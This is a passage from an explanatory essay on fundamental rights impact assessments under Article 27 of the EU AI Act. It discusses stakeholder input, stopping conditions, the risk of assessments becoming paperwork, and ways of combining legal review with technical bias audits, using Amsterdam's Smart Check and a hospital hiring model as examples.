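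The people affected do not all agree. Of the six jobseekers FRA spoke to about AI in recruitment, some thought it could reduce bias, but most worried that it might reinforce existing bias. In discussions about the software for detecting false complaints, one person preferred dealing with a human even though police officers can be biased, while another thought that humans were the source of any bias. A hospital that invites one representative may hear only one side of such a disagreement.

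Even a well-chosen group may have little influence, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found. Regulators could at least require organisations to publish the objections they receive and explain why they rejected them.

### What result should stop a project?

Article 27 does not set a score at which an organisation must abandon a system. An assessor cannot declare a violation either, because that decision belongs to the courts. FRA says that organisations should ask before deployment whether they can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and it accepts that some risks may be too high.

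An organisation could write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop. The hospital might decide to stop if it has no legal basis for using the data, if it cannot explain the gap between groups, or if the model does no better than its staff. The first condition follows from the law, but the hospital would have to choose and defend the other two. Amsterdam had a stopping condition for bias, but apparently none for necessity.

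### Do assessments become paperwork?

One official who develops and uses AI for public benefits told FRA that people were "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. An organisation with so many rules to follow may complete a fundamental rights impact assessment without changing what it does. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, the two human rights organisations wrote their guide partly to prevent these assessments from becoming formal compliance exercises.

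The 2026 amendments may make this more likely. The GDPR already requires many organisations to assess the risks of processing personal data. The original Article 27, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, said the rights assessment should "complement" this data protection assessment where the two overlapped. The new version lets organisations refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection.

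There is a reasonable case for the change, since describing the same database twice adds no protection. The text also allows it only where the data protection assessment already meets an obligation, so a school could not use it to leave out the right to education. But an official in a hurry might still leave that right out, and the omission would be corrected only if a regulator noticed it.

FRA calls for independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. Equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights can obtain an organisation's documents through the market surveillance authority. But FRA has also found that some data protection authorities already lack the resources for their work, so this oversight may be weaker in practice than it looks.

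Some of FRA's interviewees were more optimistic. An expert on employment thought that if officials had asked whether the Dutch childcare benefits system violated fundamental rights, they would probably have decided not to use it. That may be true, although Amsterdam asked such questions and still developed Smart Check.

### Does scoring turn rights into risks?

A deeper criticism is that the method weakens rights. A person has a right whether or not a violation is likely, but a risk score lets an organisation accept a small chance of violating it in return for some benefit. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova argues that negotiators lowered the protection offered by the treaty HUDERIA accompanies, and that the treaty's risk-based approach is part of the problem. Her criticism concerns the treaty, but a scoring method could have the same effect.

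FRA partly answers this objection. It defines a risk as any potential interference with a right, and says that organisations must either avoid the interference or reduce it to what they can justify. On this view, a low score does not make an interference lawful. For instance, if the hospital has no legal basis for reading applicants' social media posts, it should not read them, however unlikely it thinks harm is.

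This suggests that assessors should first answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law permits the use of the data, and then use scores to prioritise the remaining problems. The criticism is strongest when an organisation treats the final score as its justification.

### Comparing and combining the two methods

Amsterdam used both methods on Smart Check and stopped it because of bias. That does not show that bias tests are the better method, because the city had agreed in advance to act on them. A fair comparison would have two separate teams assess the same system, each using one method, and would record which problems each team found, what the work cost and what the organisation changed. In the hiring example, the audit team would probably be better at finding the gap between groups, and the rights team at noticing that nobody had told applicants about the model.

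An organisation needs both kinds of finding, but Article 27 does not guarantee it will get them. The developer must supply information about how the system performs for particular groups, but that information may be based on other employers' applicants. The amended Act lets the hospital use sensitive data to look for bias in its own results, but states that this creates no obligation to do so.

Several research teams have tried to bring legal and technical review together. In *AI-fairness* (2025), Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues describe first trying to get experts from different fields to agree on one method. They gave up because the literature was too large and the discussions took too long. Instead they designed FAIRBRIDGE, a questionnaire that experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science can keep extending.

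The managers responsible for a system answer the questions, and its developers supply the technical details. General questions come first, and each answer determines which questions come next. A hospital might start by saying that it already has a model and data. Later questions could establish which groups the law protects, whether the hospital trusts its record of who was qualified, and which metric suits those answers. The software can suggest answers based on practices that an expert could check, but the managers make the decisions. This would help connect a legal concern to a measurement, as long as the experts had thought to include the right question.

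AEQUITAS, an EU-funded project, has built a larger set of tools. According to its summary on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, the tools include a method for designing fair systems, software for running fairness tests, and synthetic data for those tests. The project tried them in healthcare, human resources, education and services for vulnerable groups. EU guidance on regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing new systems) now draws on its methods. The summary does not report how often the tools changed a decision or found something that an ordinary bias audit had missed.

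He and colleagues divided the work differently when they developed their system for monitoring hiring. Lawyers and the recruitment company first wrote their requirements separately. Computer scientists then worked with the company on a design while the lawyers advised on compliance. This process included the legal conditions from the start, but it required a specialist team and a large company, and few hospitals could match those resources.

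Most personnel departments will depend on the software they buy. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight tools that let people without much technical knowledge build models. Very few had a dashboard showing fairness metrics for different groups, and most gave users too little help finding and correcting bias. A hospital with such a tool could complete an assessment and still have no figure to support its rating for discrimination.
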